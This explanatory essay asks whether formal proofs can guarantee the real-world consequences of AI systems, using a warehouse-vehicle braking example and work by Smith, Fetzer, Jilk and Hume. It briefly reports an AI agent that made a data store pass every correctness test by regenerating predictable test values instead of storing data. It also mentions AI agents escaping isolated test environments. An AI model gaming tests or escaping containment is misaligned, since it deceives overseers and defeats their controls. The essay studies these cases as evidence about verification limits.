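# Can the real-world consequences of AI behaviour be formally guaranteed?

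## What a proof about a machine says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a precisely stated requirement. Unlike a test, which shows what happened on one occasion, a proof covers every case that a mathematical description of the machine allows. Engineers have applied such proofs to aircraft controllers and to the core of an operating system, and for about a decade researchers have been trying to extend them to artificial intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with this aim. Under these proposals, an AI system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it.

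The value of a formal guarantee depends on what a proof can establish, which is first a question of logic and then one of engineering.

### Deduction and induction

*The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides reasoning into deductive (demonstrative) and inductive (non-demonstrative). If the premises of a valid deductive argument are true, its conclusion must be true. For example, every vehicle in the warehouse has brakes, and this vehicle is in the warehouse, so it has brakes. Anyone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion contradicts himself. But the argument doesn't show that every vehicle in the warehouse has brakes. If a mechanic has removed the brakes from one of them, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion may be false.

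Inductive reasoning goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. If a vehicle has stopped in time on ten thousand occasions, it is sensible to believe that it will stop in time tomorrow, but it could still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* also notes that adding a true premise to a good induction can ruin it. In this case, the premise could be that someone washed the floor overnight. The conclusion of a valid deduction still follows whatever premises are added.

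Mathematical proofs are deductive, while tests provide inductive evidence. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. They add that formal verification can show that none remain in the model, but not whether the model is realistic.

### The parts of a formal guarantee

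A proof starts from statements, so someone has to describe a physical machine before proving anything about it. A *formal model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings that one can prove theorems about. Its *world model* is the part that describes what happens in the world when the system acts. For a vehicle, the formal model includes the control program, and the world model includes how quickly the vehicle slows once the brakes are on.

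*Trustworthy AI* (2020) formulates the task as showing that a model M satisfies a property P. Practitioners often specify the environment, E, separately to make their assumptions about it explicit. If M is a printer driver, E might be a model of the operating system, but if M controls a moving machine, E has to describe the things M moves and senses.

The property P is the *specification*, a precise statement of the behaviour or outcomes that count as acceptable. "Don't bump into things" is too vague, and Mitsch and colleagues had to choose between several readings of it for their robots. Under "static safety", the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. Under "passive safety", obstacles may move, and a collision is acceptable if the robot was standing still when it happened. A robot can satisfy passive safety and still stop where an oncoming vehicle has no room to brake, so the researchers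 added a stricter version, "passive friendly safety", which leaves the other party enough space to stop. They also point out that a robot that never moves is trivially safe, so they prove separately that theirs can reach a destination.

Each of these specifications is exact but permits something a warehouse manager might object to. The difference between the specification and what people want is the *requirement gap*. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) with a published proof of correctness, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

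The third part is the *verifier*, a procedure that tries to determine whether the model satisfies the specification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it takes a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to be checked, and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. With some tools, a "yes" comes with a certificate, which is a proof that others can check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, however hard the proof was to find. People therefore don't need to trust or understand whatever produced the proof, which matters if an AI system produced it.

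What comes out at the end is a *conditional guarantee*: a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this outcome follows".

### A vehicle that must stop

Take a driverless warehouse vehicle heading straight for a fixed obstacle, say a rack of shelves. The program on board is very simple. It reads the distance to the obstacle and applies the brakes when the reading falls to a set threshold. The specification is that the vehicle must not be moving when it reaches the obstacle. The formal model contains these assumptions:

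- The vehicle travels at no more than 2 m/s and does not speed up on the approach.
- The brakes take full effect within 0.1 s of the reading falling to the threshold.
- Full braking slows the vehicle by at least 4 m/s every second (4 m/s²).
- The distance reading is within 0.05 m of the true distance.
- The vehicle starts far enough away for its first reading to be above the threshold.

Before the brakes act, the vehicle covers at most its speed v multiplied by its reaction time t, which is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. Braking at a rate b then takes v/b seconds, here half a second. The speed falls steadily from 2 m/s to zero over that time, so it averages 1 m/s and the vehicle covers another 0.5 m. In symbols, the braking distance is half the speed times the braking time, or v²/2b. The total is

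vt + v²/2b = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m.

The sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m, so a reading of 0.75 m might mean a true distance of only 0.70 m, which is just enough. The theorem is therefore that, under the listed assumptions, a vehicle that brakes at a reading of 0.75 m always avoids the collision.

The word "always" is justified because a lower speed, a quicker reaction, stronger brakes or a more accurate sensor can only help. The calculation takes the worst permitted value of each, and so it covers the infinitely many combinations that are less bad. (In the very worst case the vehicle comes to rest just touching the rack. Any extra margin at all removes that case.)

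A verifier is useful here for catching mistakes. Suppose an engineer forgets the sensor error and sets the threshold at 0.70 m. The verifier would reject that threshold and produce a counterexample, such as a run in which the sensor reads 0.70 m when the rack is 0.65 m away, the brakes take the full 0.1 s to act, and they slow the vehicle at exactly 4 m/s². The vehicle then hits the rack at about 0.6 m/s. A test team might run the vehicle for weeks without encountering that combination.

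Mitsch and colleagues proved a richer version of the same result with KeYmaera, a theorem-proving program for systems that mix software with physical motion. Their robot steers along curves and may still be accelerating, at a rate up to A, when it ought to be braking. With ε for the reaction time, the distance it must keep from a stationary obstacle is more than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Setting A to zero gives back the formula for the warehouse vehicle. A further theorem allows for an error in the robot's knowledge of its own position, and the required distance grows by exactly the size of the error, as it did above. Because the proofs use letters instead of numbers, each applies to every robot that fits its description. A robot moving at 1 m/s, with A and b both at 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 s, needs 0.61 m, or 0.33 m if its brakes are twice as strong.

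So a great deal depends on b. The researchers say a user can take its value from the specification of the brakes or from the braking that the current terrain allows. These values may differ greatly, and the proof is equally valid for both.

If the warehouse floor is wet, the tyres slip and full braking gives only 1.5 m/s². The braking distance rises from 0.5 m to 1.33 m, and the stopping distance to 1.53 m. The program still applies the brakes at a reading of 0.75 m, when the true distance is at most 0.80 m, so the vehicle hits the rack at about 1.5 m/s, three quarters of its original speed. It would hit the rack even if it reacted instantly.

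The theorem is still true, because only a collision in which all the assumptions held would refute it, and here the third assumption was false. The error lies in the *model gap*, the difference between the formal model and the world in which the system runs. An engineer who learns about the wet floor can put 1.5 m/s² into the formula, add the sensor error and raise the threshold to 1.59 m (rounded up for safety). The resulting theorem is also true, but it gives no guarantee if spilled oil makes the floor more slippery still. A model can cover a range of floors, but the limits of that range are also assumptions. A longer proof would not supply the missing fact about the floor either, because its own premises would need support.

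### Computation, output and consequence

People who speak of a "verified" system may have any of three things in mind, and the wet floor separates them.

The narrowest level is the program's *computation*. For the vehicle, a guarantee at this level might be that the machine code compares the reading with the threshold exactly as the programmer wrote it, and that no other program on the same computer can alter either number. The seL4 proof is a real and much larger example. It shows that the kernel's binary code, in its versions for two processor families, implements its abstract specification and nothing more. Even this proof has physical premises. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it assumes that the hardware works as advertised. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and assumes that the kernel begins in a proper initial state.

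A guarantee about *outputs* covers what the program sends out, such as a brake command whenever the reading is 0.75 m or less. For a chatbot, the guarantee might be that no reply ever contains a string from a forbidden list. Such a guarantee relates inputs to outputs, and proving it requires no knowledge of floors or readers.

*Consequences* are what the outputs bring about, for example that the vehicle does not hit the rack, or that nobody comes to harm by following the chatbot's advice. Proving anything about them requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without one, a verifier can deal only with relations between inputs and outputs, whereas the properties people care about often relate inputs to outcomes. This is one of their main reasons for requiring a world model. The model may have to be very detailed. In their example of harmful advice, whether the advice hurts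 someone may depend on all sorts of facts about the world.

On the wet floor, the program compared the numbers correctly and sent the brake command on time, so guarantees about its computation and output would still have held when the machine reached the rack. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the same point about the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. He writes that the guarantee covered whether the onboard software would run correctly according to its design, but not the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI are about a model of the world, but argues that a sufficiently cautious model can still support substantial claims about safety.

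### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is a *yes-or-no proof*, which shows that, given the model, the bad outcome never happens. The vehicle theorem is an example.

The next kind of claim is a *proved bound on a probability*. The model includes things that can go wrong and limits how often they happen, and the verifier proves that the chance of failure is no higher than some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe relative to its model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. Then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Let each step be one stop by the vehicle. If the chance of a slippery floor is at most one in a million at each stop, the vehicle has at least a 99% chance of making 10,000 stops without a collision. If the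 chance may be as high as one in a thousand, the guaranteed figure for just 1,000 stops is about 37%. The arithmetic is deductive, but the one-in-a-million bound is a premise that has to come from outside the proof.

An *estimate* is weaker still, because no proof shows that the true risk is below the stated number. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. We can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. But that conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

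Some estimates come with a limited proof. A program might simulate the vehicle on one randomly chosen floor after another and count the collisions, and a theorem might show that the observed collision rate approaches the model's true rate if the program runs forever. Any actual run is finite, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that one cannot fully trust the figure at any given moment, since the search may have missed an entire type of failure, though more computing makes it more trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, methods of this kind at 6 and 7, and a sound bound on the probability of failure at 9. They reserve the term "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where a verifier can at least quantify how much it has left unexamined after a finite time.

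How strong a guarantee is doesn't depend on what it is about. A manufacturer could have a yes-or-no proof that the brake command always goes out, but only an estimate of how often the vehicle will hit something, and still truthfully advertise the product as mathematically verified. When an AI system's actions affect people, markets or other machines, the public wants to know about the consequences, but the assumptions needed to prove anything about them are the hardest to check. The question is whether anyone can prove that such a system will not cause harm in the world, rather than just have good reason to expect it, and what a guarantee is still worth if it will always depend on assumptions.

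## Why a theorem cannot certify an outcome in the world

On the wet warehouse floor, the theorem about the vehicle was true and the vehicle hit the rack anyway. Since the 1980s, several computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this can happen with any theorem about a machine, however good the proof. Their argument has four steps:

1. A proof about a machine shows that a conclusion follows from the statements that make up a formal model.
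2. The conclusion tells us about an outcome in the world only if those statements are true of the world, at least in the respects that the proof uses.
3. Whether they are true is an empirical matter. Someone has to look, measure or test, and reasoning inside the model cannot take the place of that.
4. Anyone who adds missing facts to the model gets a larger model, and whether the larger model is true of the world is again an empirical matter.

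If all four are right, we can't conclude anything about an outcome from a theorem without at least one premise from observation. The model may still be correct, and we may have good reason to trust it. An engineer who has measured the brakes every morning for a year has excellent reason to trust her figure. But that reason comes from her measurements, and past measurements do not logically entail tomorrow's (Hume's problem of induction).

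Suppose she replaces the single braking figure with a formula that accounts for the load, the rubber and the depth of water on the floor. Instead of assuming braking of at least 4 m/s², the proof now assumes that the formula is right for these tyres and that the water is never deeper than some limit. She has a better description of the floor, but more assumptions to check.

Lowering the assumed braking rate, b, to allow for a wet floor makes the assumption more likely to hold, but cannot remove it altogether. The braking distance grows without limit as b approaches zero, so no stopping distance can be guaranteed without assuming some minimum braking.

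### A model between the program and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, put the argument to a congress of physicians concerned about accidental nuclear war. He began with 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Those assessing the alarm doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm came from radar signals reflecting off the risen moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen.

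Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, and Smith saw no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed that its designers had overlooked the moon. In Smith's account, a computer system deals with the world through a model. For instance, the designers of a system for administering drugs decide that a patient's weight matters and that her taste in music doesn't. They write both the program and the specification in terms of this model. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification. It doesn't cover the relationship between the model and the patient, and Smith wrote that there was as yet no theory of that relationship. He wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency". Simulation doesn't help either, he argued, because engineers build the simulator from a model too.

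The specification may also be wrong. Smith imagines a program that has to write a number as the product of two numbers. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both versions provably meet their specifications.

Smith argues that more care could not have solved the Thule designers' problem by itself, because a model has to leave things out to be usable for calculation, whereas an action takes place in the whole world. The drug goes into the whole patient, including everything about her that the model omits. This is a good reason to think that every model omits something, but not that the omission always matters. Smith accepts as much when he writes that the Thule model failed in a "crucial and relevant way". Some models may well contain everything that bears on the outcome, but nobody can prove this from inside the model.

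### How wide the gap is inside a computer

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) applied a similar argument to the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished algorithms, which people can prove things about because they are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. Fetzer held that nobody can know how a physical machine will behave without relying on experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". One of his targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by purely deductive reasoning.

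Ten computer scientists responded to Fetzer's article with an angry letter to the journal that had published it. The letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since researchers did not claim an absolute guarantee about what happens on hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They added that he seemed unaware of work applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. In his reply, Fetzer compared the signatories to religious zealots and cited Hoare as someone who did hold the view they called a straw man. He argued that compilers and operating systems running on real machines are physical things too, so verifying them cannot give certainty about what they will do. He distinguished "absolute" verification,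 which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from "relative" verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive.

Despite the insults, the two sides held similar views. The ten insisted that researchers had never claimed certainty about physical machines. If that was true, the researchers accepted Fetzer's conclusion and resented his suggestion that they denied it. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly Smith's position. Fetzer wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

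In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise considered how much the gap between a mathematical model and a physical computer matters, and reviewed the calmer replies to Fetzer's objection. Bevier, Smith and Young conceded that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but thought the difference too small to give the objection any force. They said the aim was highly accurate prediction, not certainty. Barwise agreed that there is usually no mathematical proof that a model fits the thing modelled, and he gave the name "Fallacy of Identification" to the mistake of treating the two as the same. He also thought that the models of computers used in these proofs were better than most models in applied mathematics, and that people had good reasons to trust them.

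That seems right for computers, because manufacturers work hard to make chips behave like textbook logic. But nobody designs weather or people to match a model, and an AI system's consequences depend on both.

### Outside the computer

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, directs the argument at researchers who wrote of "ensuring" or "proving" that general AI would be safe. By general AI he means a system able to operate in any environment. He describes an agent's history as a string of alternating actions and perceptions, y₁x₁y₂x₂…, and supposes that somebody has marked a set of these histories, G, as "Good". Verification means checking whether the agent always chooses an action that keeps its history inside G, and validation means checking whether G was the right set.

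The set G lists only the agent's inputs and outputs, but people care about what happens afterwards. Validating G therefore requires working backwards from acceptable outcomes to acceptable actions, which takes a model of the world. Jilk points out that physics is incomplete and often allows only limited prediction. Much of what an AI system does also affects people, and the psychological and sociological models needed to predict those effects are far less successful. He concludes that attempts at validation are "futile" if the concern is with physical outcomes.

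Jilk also shows how a proof can be about the wrong thing. In his example, a component inside the agent has only two possible outputs, "choose a good action" and "choose a bad action", and is programmed always to produce the first. The developers could easily prove that this component meets its specification and say that their agent has provably good intentions, but what the agent does would still depend on the rest of its code. Jilk sees a less extreme version of this in designs where the proof covers only an abstract decision-making layer. A rule such as "never kill a human" requires an account of what killing is, and no list of methods and weapons will ever be complete. If the rule instead forbids the agent to *cause* a death, the same difficulty arises in defining "cause".

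Jilk's premise that validation would require a complete physical model of the world is stronger than it needs to be. The vehicle theorem used only five assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system is used. A theorem about one rack can leave out nearly everything, but it must include everything that could affect whether this vehicle reaches this rack, and whether it does is an empirical question.

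So "futile" looks too strong for a vehicle in a closed warehouse, where people can inspect the floor and keep others out. The claim is much more plausible for a system that may act anywhere. Jilk limits his conclusion to certainty about general AI and allows that the same methods may be useful in narrow domains.

### Why a larger model does not settle the matter

A recent case from software shows how the two kinds of gap work together. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. It did this by regenerating the values when asked instead of storing them. The test values were predictable, so the program needed to keep only a starting number.

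There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put into it. There was also a model gap, because the test values were predictable and real users' values are not. Closing either gap would have left the other open. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from an "evaluation gap", in which a program breaks the stated requirements in a case that the model allows but the tests miss. A sound proof closes an evaluation gap, but not the other two.

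Krentsel and colleagues think that, for systems in an open and changing world, better engineering generally cannot close the other two gaps and certify that they are closed. The model gap consists of whatever the model omits or misrepresents, so reasoning within the model cannot show that the gap is absent. An engineer could test in the real world instead, but some conditions are too rare, too expensive or too dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet. For example, a program for a graphics processor might run correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory. A complete formal description of the world would allow a proof to cover everything, but that description would itself be a model that has to be checked against reality. The same is true of a world model that an AI system learns from video and interaction, though it may well be more accurate than a hand-written one.

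The requirement gap is hard to close for other reasons. People can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the general rule behind their judgement, and they change their minds as they see what a system does. A manager may not realise that she wants to approve large refunds herself until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. A program that learns to imitate her judgements does not fully solve this, since it could match every decision on record and still differ from her on the next.

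Krentsel and colleagues argue from the kinds of evidence that people have. Their argument isn't an impossibility theorem, and they don't present it as one. They restrict the conclusion to open, changing systems, and their examples include the July 2026 incidents, in which AI agents got out of supposedly isolated test environments. The restriction matters because both gaps do seem to close in some cases.

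### An adder and all possible worlds

Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. If that is all anyone wants from it, the specification matches what people want, and the model can include everything relevant: all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and the rules of Boolean logic that govern the circuit. A proof then settles whether the adder does what people want.

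Both gaps close for the adder because someone has fixed in advance what counts as the requirement and what counts as the world. The circuit adds 200 and 100 to get 44, which is correct if the requirement is the sum modulo 256 but wrong if it is the ordinary total. The world here consists only of Boolean logic and excludes the physical chip. A manufactured chip can overheat or suffer a fault, and Krentsel and colleagues say that timing, power, temperature and faults would each require a larger specification and a larger model, which could have gaps of their own. The adder is therefore an exception for claims about a circuit's logic, but not for claims about what a particular chip will do tomorrow.

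A proof can do without assumptions about the world in at least one trivial case. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, nothing can violate it, and a single step of logic proves that the program meets it. This refutes the claim that no real program can ever be verified against anything, but a vehicle that hits the rack at full speed also meets such a specification.

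At the top of their scale of world models, Dalrymple and colleagues put using no world model and proving that the specification holds in every possible world. The vehicle's braking rule cannot meet this standard if the specification is about collisions, because in some possible worlds the floor has no friction, and in others someone pushes the rack into the vehicle's path. A guarantee about the program's outputs, such as the brake command at 0.75 m, could meet it, but on a physical computer even that guarantee assumes the hardware works.

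The vehicle theorem is an if-then statement, so it holds in every possible world, including those with frictionless floors. To conclude from it that the vehicle will not hit the rack, someone has to know that its assumptions are true in the actual world.

### Whether probability escapes

A probabilistic guarantee depends on a model just as a yes-or-no proof does. A manufacturer might be content with a proved bound on the chance of a collision, but the bound can be relied on only if the model is right about how often floors are slippery and readings are faulty.

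The model's own reliability can go into the calculation. Let "model" stand for the event that everything the proof assumes is true while the system runs. The system can be safe in two ways, either with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so

P(safe) = P(safe given model) × P(model) + P(safe given not model) × P(not model).

The proof puts a lower limit on P(safe given model). It provides no information about what happens when the assumptions fail, so a cautious person counts the last term as zero. That leaves

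P(safe) ≥ P(safe given model) × P(model).

If a system's proved probability of safety is 0.999999 and the chance that the proof's assumptions hold is 0.95, the guaranteed chance of safety is just under 0.95. Raising the proved probability to 1 would bring the guarantee to exactly 0.95, so being surer of the assumptions would improve it far more.

The real chance of safety may be higher than this lower limit. If the floor is wet but the vehicle is moving at only 1 m/s, it needs about 0.43 m to stop and misses the rack, even though one of the assumptions was false. The assumptions should also be limits instead of exact values. The assumption that the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 4 m/s² can have a high probability, but the chance that they slow it by exactly 4 m/s² is practically zero, and with that assumption the formula would guarantee nothing.

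In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of safety over n steps, which applies the same idea one step at a time. The bound follows if, at each step, the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The probability that the model is still right is then at least 1 − ε after one step, (1 − ε)² after two, and (1 − ε)ⁿ after n.

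If the chance of error at each decision is one in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the guaranteed probability after a million decisions (n = 10⁶) is (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million in about 28 hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% over the same million decisions, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. For any fixed ε above zero, the guaranteed probability approaches zero if the system runs for long enough.

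The condition "given that the model has been right so far" matters, though the footnote doesn't state it explicitly. If we know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the errors might be spread so that no two ever occur in the same run, and the guaranteed probability of an error-free run is then only 1 − nε, which is zero for these numbers. Real errors often cluster, since a floor that is wet at one stop is probably still wet at the next, and clustering makes an error-free run more likely. But someone has to find out how the errors cluster, which is another fact about the world.

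The warehouse team could estimate ε from how often the floor was wet in past years, which helps if the coming year is similar, or they could ask an expert to estimate it. They could also model the cleaning schedule and the leaks in the roof, and prove from that model that the floor is wet on fewer than one stop in a million. But the proof would depend on that model, which might itself be wrong with some probability. The footnote's argument goes from what "we have reason to believe" about the model to what we "should believe" about safety. The calculation therefore produces a degree of belief, which is only as good as the evidence for ε.

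Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model include uncertainty about itself, for example by spreading probability over many candidate models. This is an improvement, because the guarantee gets weaker when the evidence is thin. But the guarantee still depends on which candidates are included and how much weight each gets. If the designers at Thule had averaged over a hundred models of incoming missiles and none had included the moon, the average would have omitted it too. They could have reserved some probability for "something we haven't thought of", but it is hard to see what would have justified one number over another. Economists and philosophers use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases like this, where no probability can be justified.

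### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that this would count against every approach to AI safety, because any strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

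This reply is a good defence of proof against rival methods. Someone who trusts a self-driving car because it did well in tests is assuming that next year's roads will be like the test roads, and may never have written that down. People can dispute, measure and correct an assumption once it is written down. Even Smith thought that trying to prove a program correct was very useful, because it forces people to set out their model clearly and often reveals mistakes.

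But the reply doesn't restore certainty. Jilk was objecting to the use of words like "guarantee" and "prove" about outcomes, and those words aren't justified just because nobody else can offer certainty either. Nor does a formal model make every assumption explicit. The Thule designers never considered that the moon might reflect their signals, so they wrote down no assumption about it. A reader can question each assumption listed in a proof, but the list omits whatever its author overlooked. A proof can also make things worse by inspiring too much confidence. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof about the wrong model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively".

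Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for optimism on the grounds that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only if accurate models of the world are possible. But a safety guarantee needs a model that covers everything the system might do, including things nobody planned, whereas a planner needs accuracy only for the steps it intends to take and can correct mistakes along the way. A model can also be accurate without anyone being able to show that it is.

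Every method rests on assumptions, but the assumptions differ. A proof covers every case that the model allows. A month of driving on the actual floor covers far fewer cases, but it may reveal problems the model leaves out, such as a leak in the roof. Smith saw proof as, at best, extra insurance on top of experience in use. He worried about systems for which no such experience was possible, such as the missile-defence system that the United States was then planning. By one estimate it would need at least ten million lines of code, and only a nuclear attack could have tested it under real conditions.

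## The problem of induction and the laws of physics

The assumption that failed in the warehouse was about one floor, which an engineer can inspect. The proof also relies on assumptions that nobody would think to inspect, such as that rubber will grip dry concrete tomorrow as it does today, and that the transistors in the vehicle's computer (the tiny electrical switches that make up a processor) will keep switching. The seL4 proof depends on laws of this kind too. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can prove that such a law will hold in a case nobody has observed.

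### Hume's dilemma

In one common kind of transistor, current flows when the voltage on a terminal called the gate is above a certain threshold. Engineers have seen this happen an enormous number of times and expect it to happen tomorrow. Hume pointed out in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that an expectation like this depends on the principle that cases we have not experienced resemble those we have, which philosophers now call the uniformity principle. He looked for an argument to support it there and again, more briefly, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his *Enquiry* (1748).

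Hume divided all reasoning into two kinds. The first, demonstrative reasoning, works as mathematics does, without relying on experience, and can prove only what it would be contradictory to deny. But it is not contradictory to suppose that the course of nature will change. Hume asks the reader to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. We can just as easily imagine that a transistor will block the current tomorrow at the same voltage that let it through today, so no demonstration can rule this out.

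Reasoning from experience also cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes this. Arguing that nature will probably stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is therefore, in Hume's words, "going in a circle". He concludes that we "suppose, but are never able to prove" that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

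It also does not help to deduce that current will flow tomorrow from the premise that it always flows above the threshold, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the premise.

A physicist can derive how transistors switch from the behaviour of electrons in silicon, rather than just counting transistors, but she still has to justify assuming that electrons will behave tomorrow as they did today. Hume considered a similar case, a law about the force of moving bodies. Geometry helps us to apply the law to a machine, he wrote, but we learn the law only from experience, and abstract reasoning "could never lead us one step towards the knowledge of it". The physicist's derivation is still valuable, because the laws about electrons have far more evidence behind them than any one type of transistor does.

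She might also say that silicon has a *power* to conduct under these conditions, and that things keep their powers. Hume grants the power for the sake of argument, but past experience then shows, at most, that this piece of silicon had it when the current flowed. If she replies that such powers have always lasted, she is arguing from past experience again.

Some philosophers accept the circular argument that induction has worked well, so by induction it will go on working. They see nothing wrong with using a basic form of reasoning to justify itself, and point out that even deduction can't be justified to someone who refuses to make deductions. But a ridiculous rule can pass the same test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone always expects the opposite of what has usually happened. His predictions have nearly always failed, so by his own rule they will now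 start to succeed. Defenders of the circular argument concede that it can't persuade a sceptic, but they value it as a check that our beliefs are consistent.

Hume thought we should rely on experience, and wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. He thought that habit, rather than reasoning, leads us to expect the future to resemble the past, and that we could hardly live without this habit. An engineer can accept this and go on using transistors, but she can't claim to have proved that they will work.

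### Two laws that fit the same data

Hume argued that we cannot prove a law will continue to hold. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is also doubtful whether we know which law our observations support.

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman (1955) regarded the old problem of induction as dissolved. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it obeys the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions we are prepared to accept. If the two conflict, we adjust one or the other. He thought the same was true of induction, and that philosophers should stop asking for "guarantees that we do not have". They still had to explain which predictions count as good inductions.

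His famous example uses an invented colour word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Before *t*, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The rule "what has held of all observed cases holds of all cases" therefore yields both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These conclusions conflict for every emerald first examined after *t*.

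"Green" is open to the same objection as "grue", that it is an artificial word whose definition includes a date, if one starts from a different vocabulary. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a text from the University of Notre Dame, explains that one can define a partner word, "bleen", with the two colours exchanged. Something is then green if it is grue and someone has examined it before the chosen time, or if it is bleen and nobody has. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore need a date to define "green".

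The transistor law has rivals of the same kind. One is a "dated law", under which current flows above the threshold until the end of 2030 and never afterwards. It fits every measurement made so far, and it will fit every measurement made before the end of 2030. There is another such law for every other future date.

Nobody believes in the dated law, and one good reason to reject it is that nothing physicists know about silicon depends on the calendar. But this reason depends on other laws, and each of them has dated rivals too. Some regularities do end on a date. A program that stores the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 can work correctly every day until 19 January 2038, when the count becomes too large to store. A programmer who knows how the counter works can predict this failure, but someone who knows only that the program has worked every day for decades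 can't.

### What a million successes are worth

The argument so far has been about proof, but an engineer might be content with a high probability. In *Hume, probability, and induction*, Stove (1965) argues that Hume used "demonstrative" and "probable" to sort arguments by the kind of premise they have, and never considered whether past successes might make future ones probable without proving them. If Stove is right, the mathematics of probability might justify inferences from past to future despite Hume's dilemma.

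Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic calculation in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Suppose that each use of a transistor either succeeds or fails, with a fixed but unknown success rate r, and that the uses are independent given r. Before seeing any results, we treat every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called a *prior*, and it is *uniform* because it favours no value.

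If the rate is r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. Averaging this over all values of r gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m successes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next m uses will all succeed, once n have succeeded without a failure:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million successes, the probability that the next use will succeed is about 0.999999. But the probability that the next million uses will all succeed is only about one half. For the next billion it is about one in a thousand, and it approaches zero as the number of future uses grows. A processor has many transistors, each of which may switch millions of times a second, so a record of a million successes is a poor basis for trusting one.

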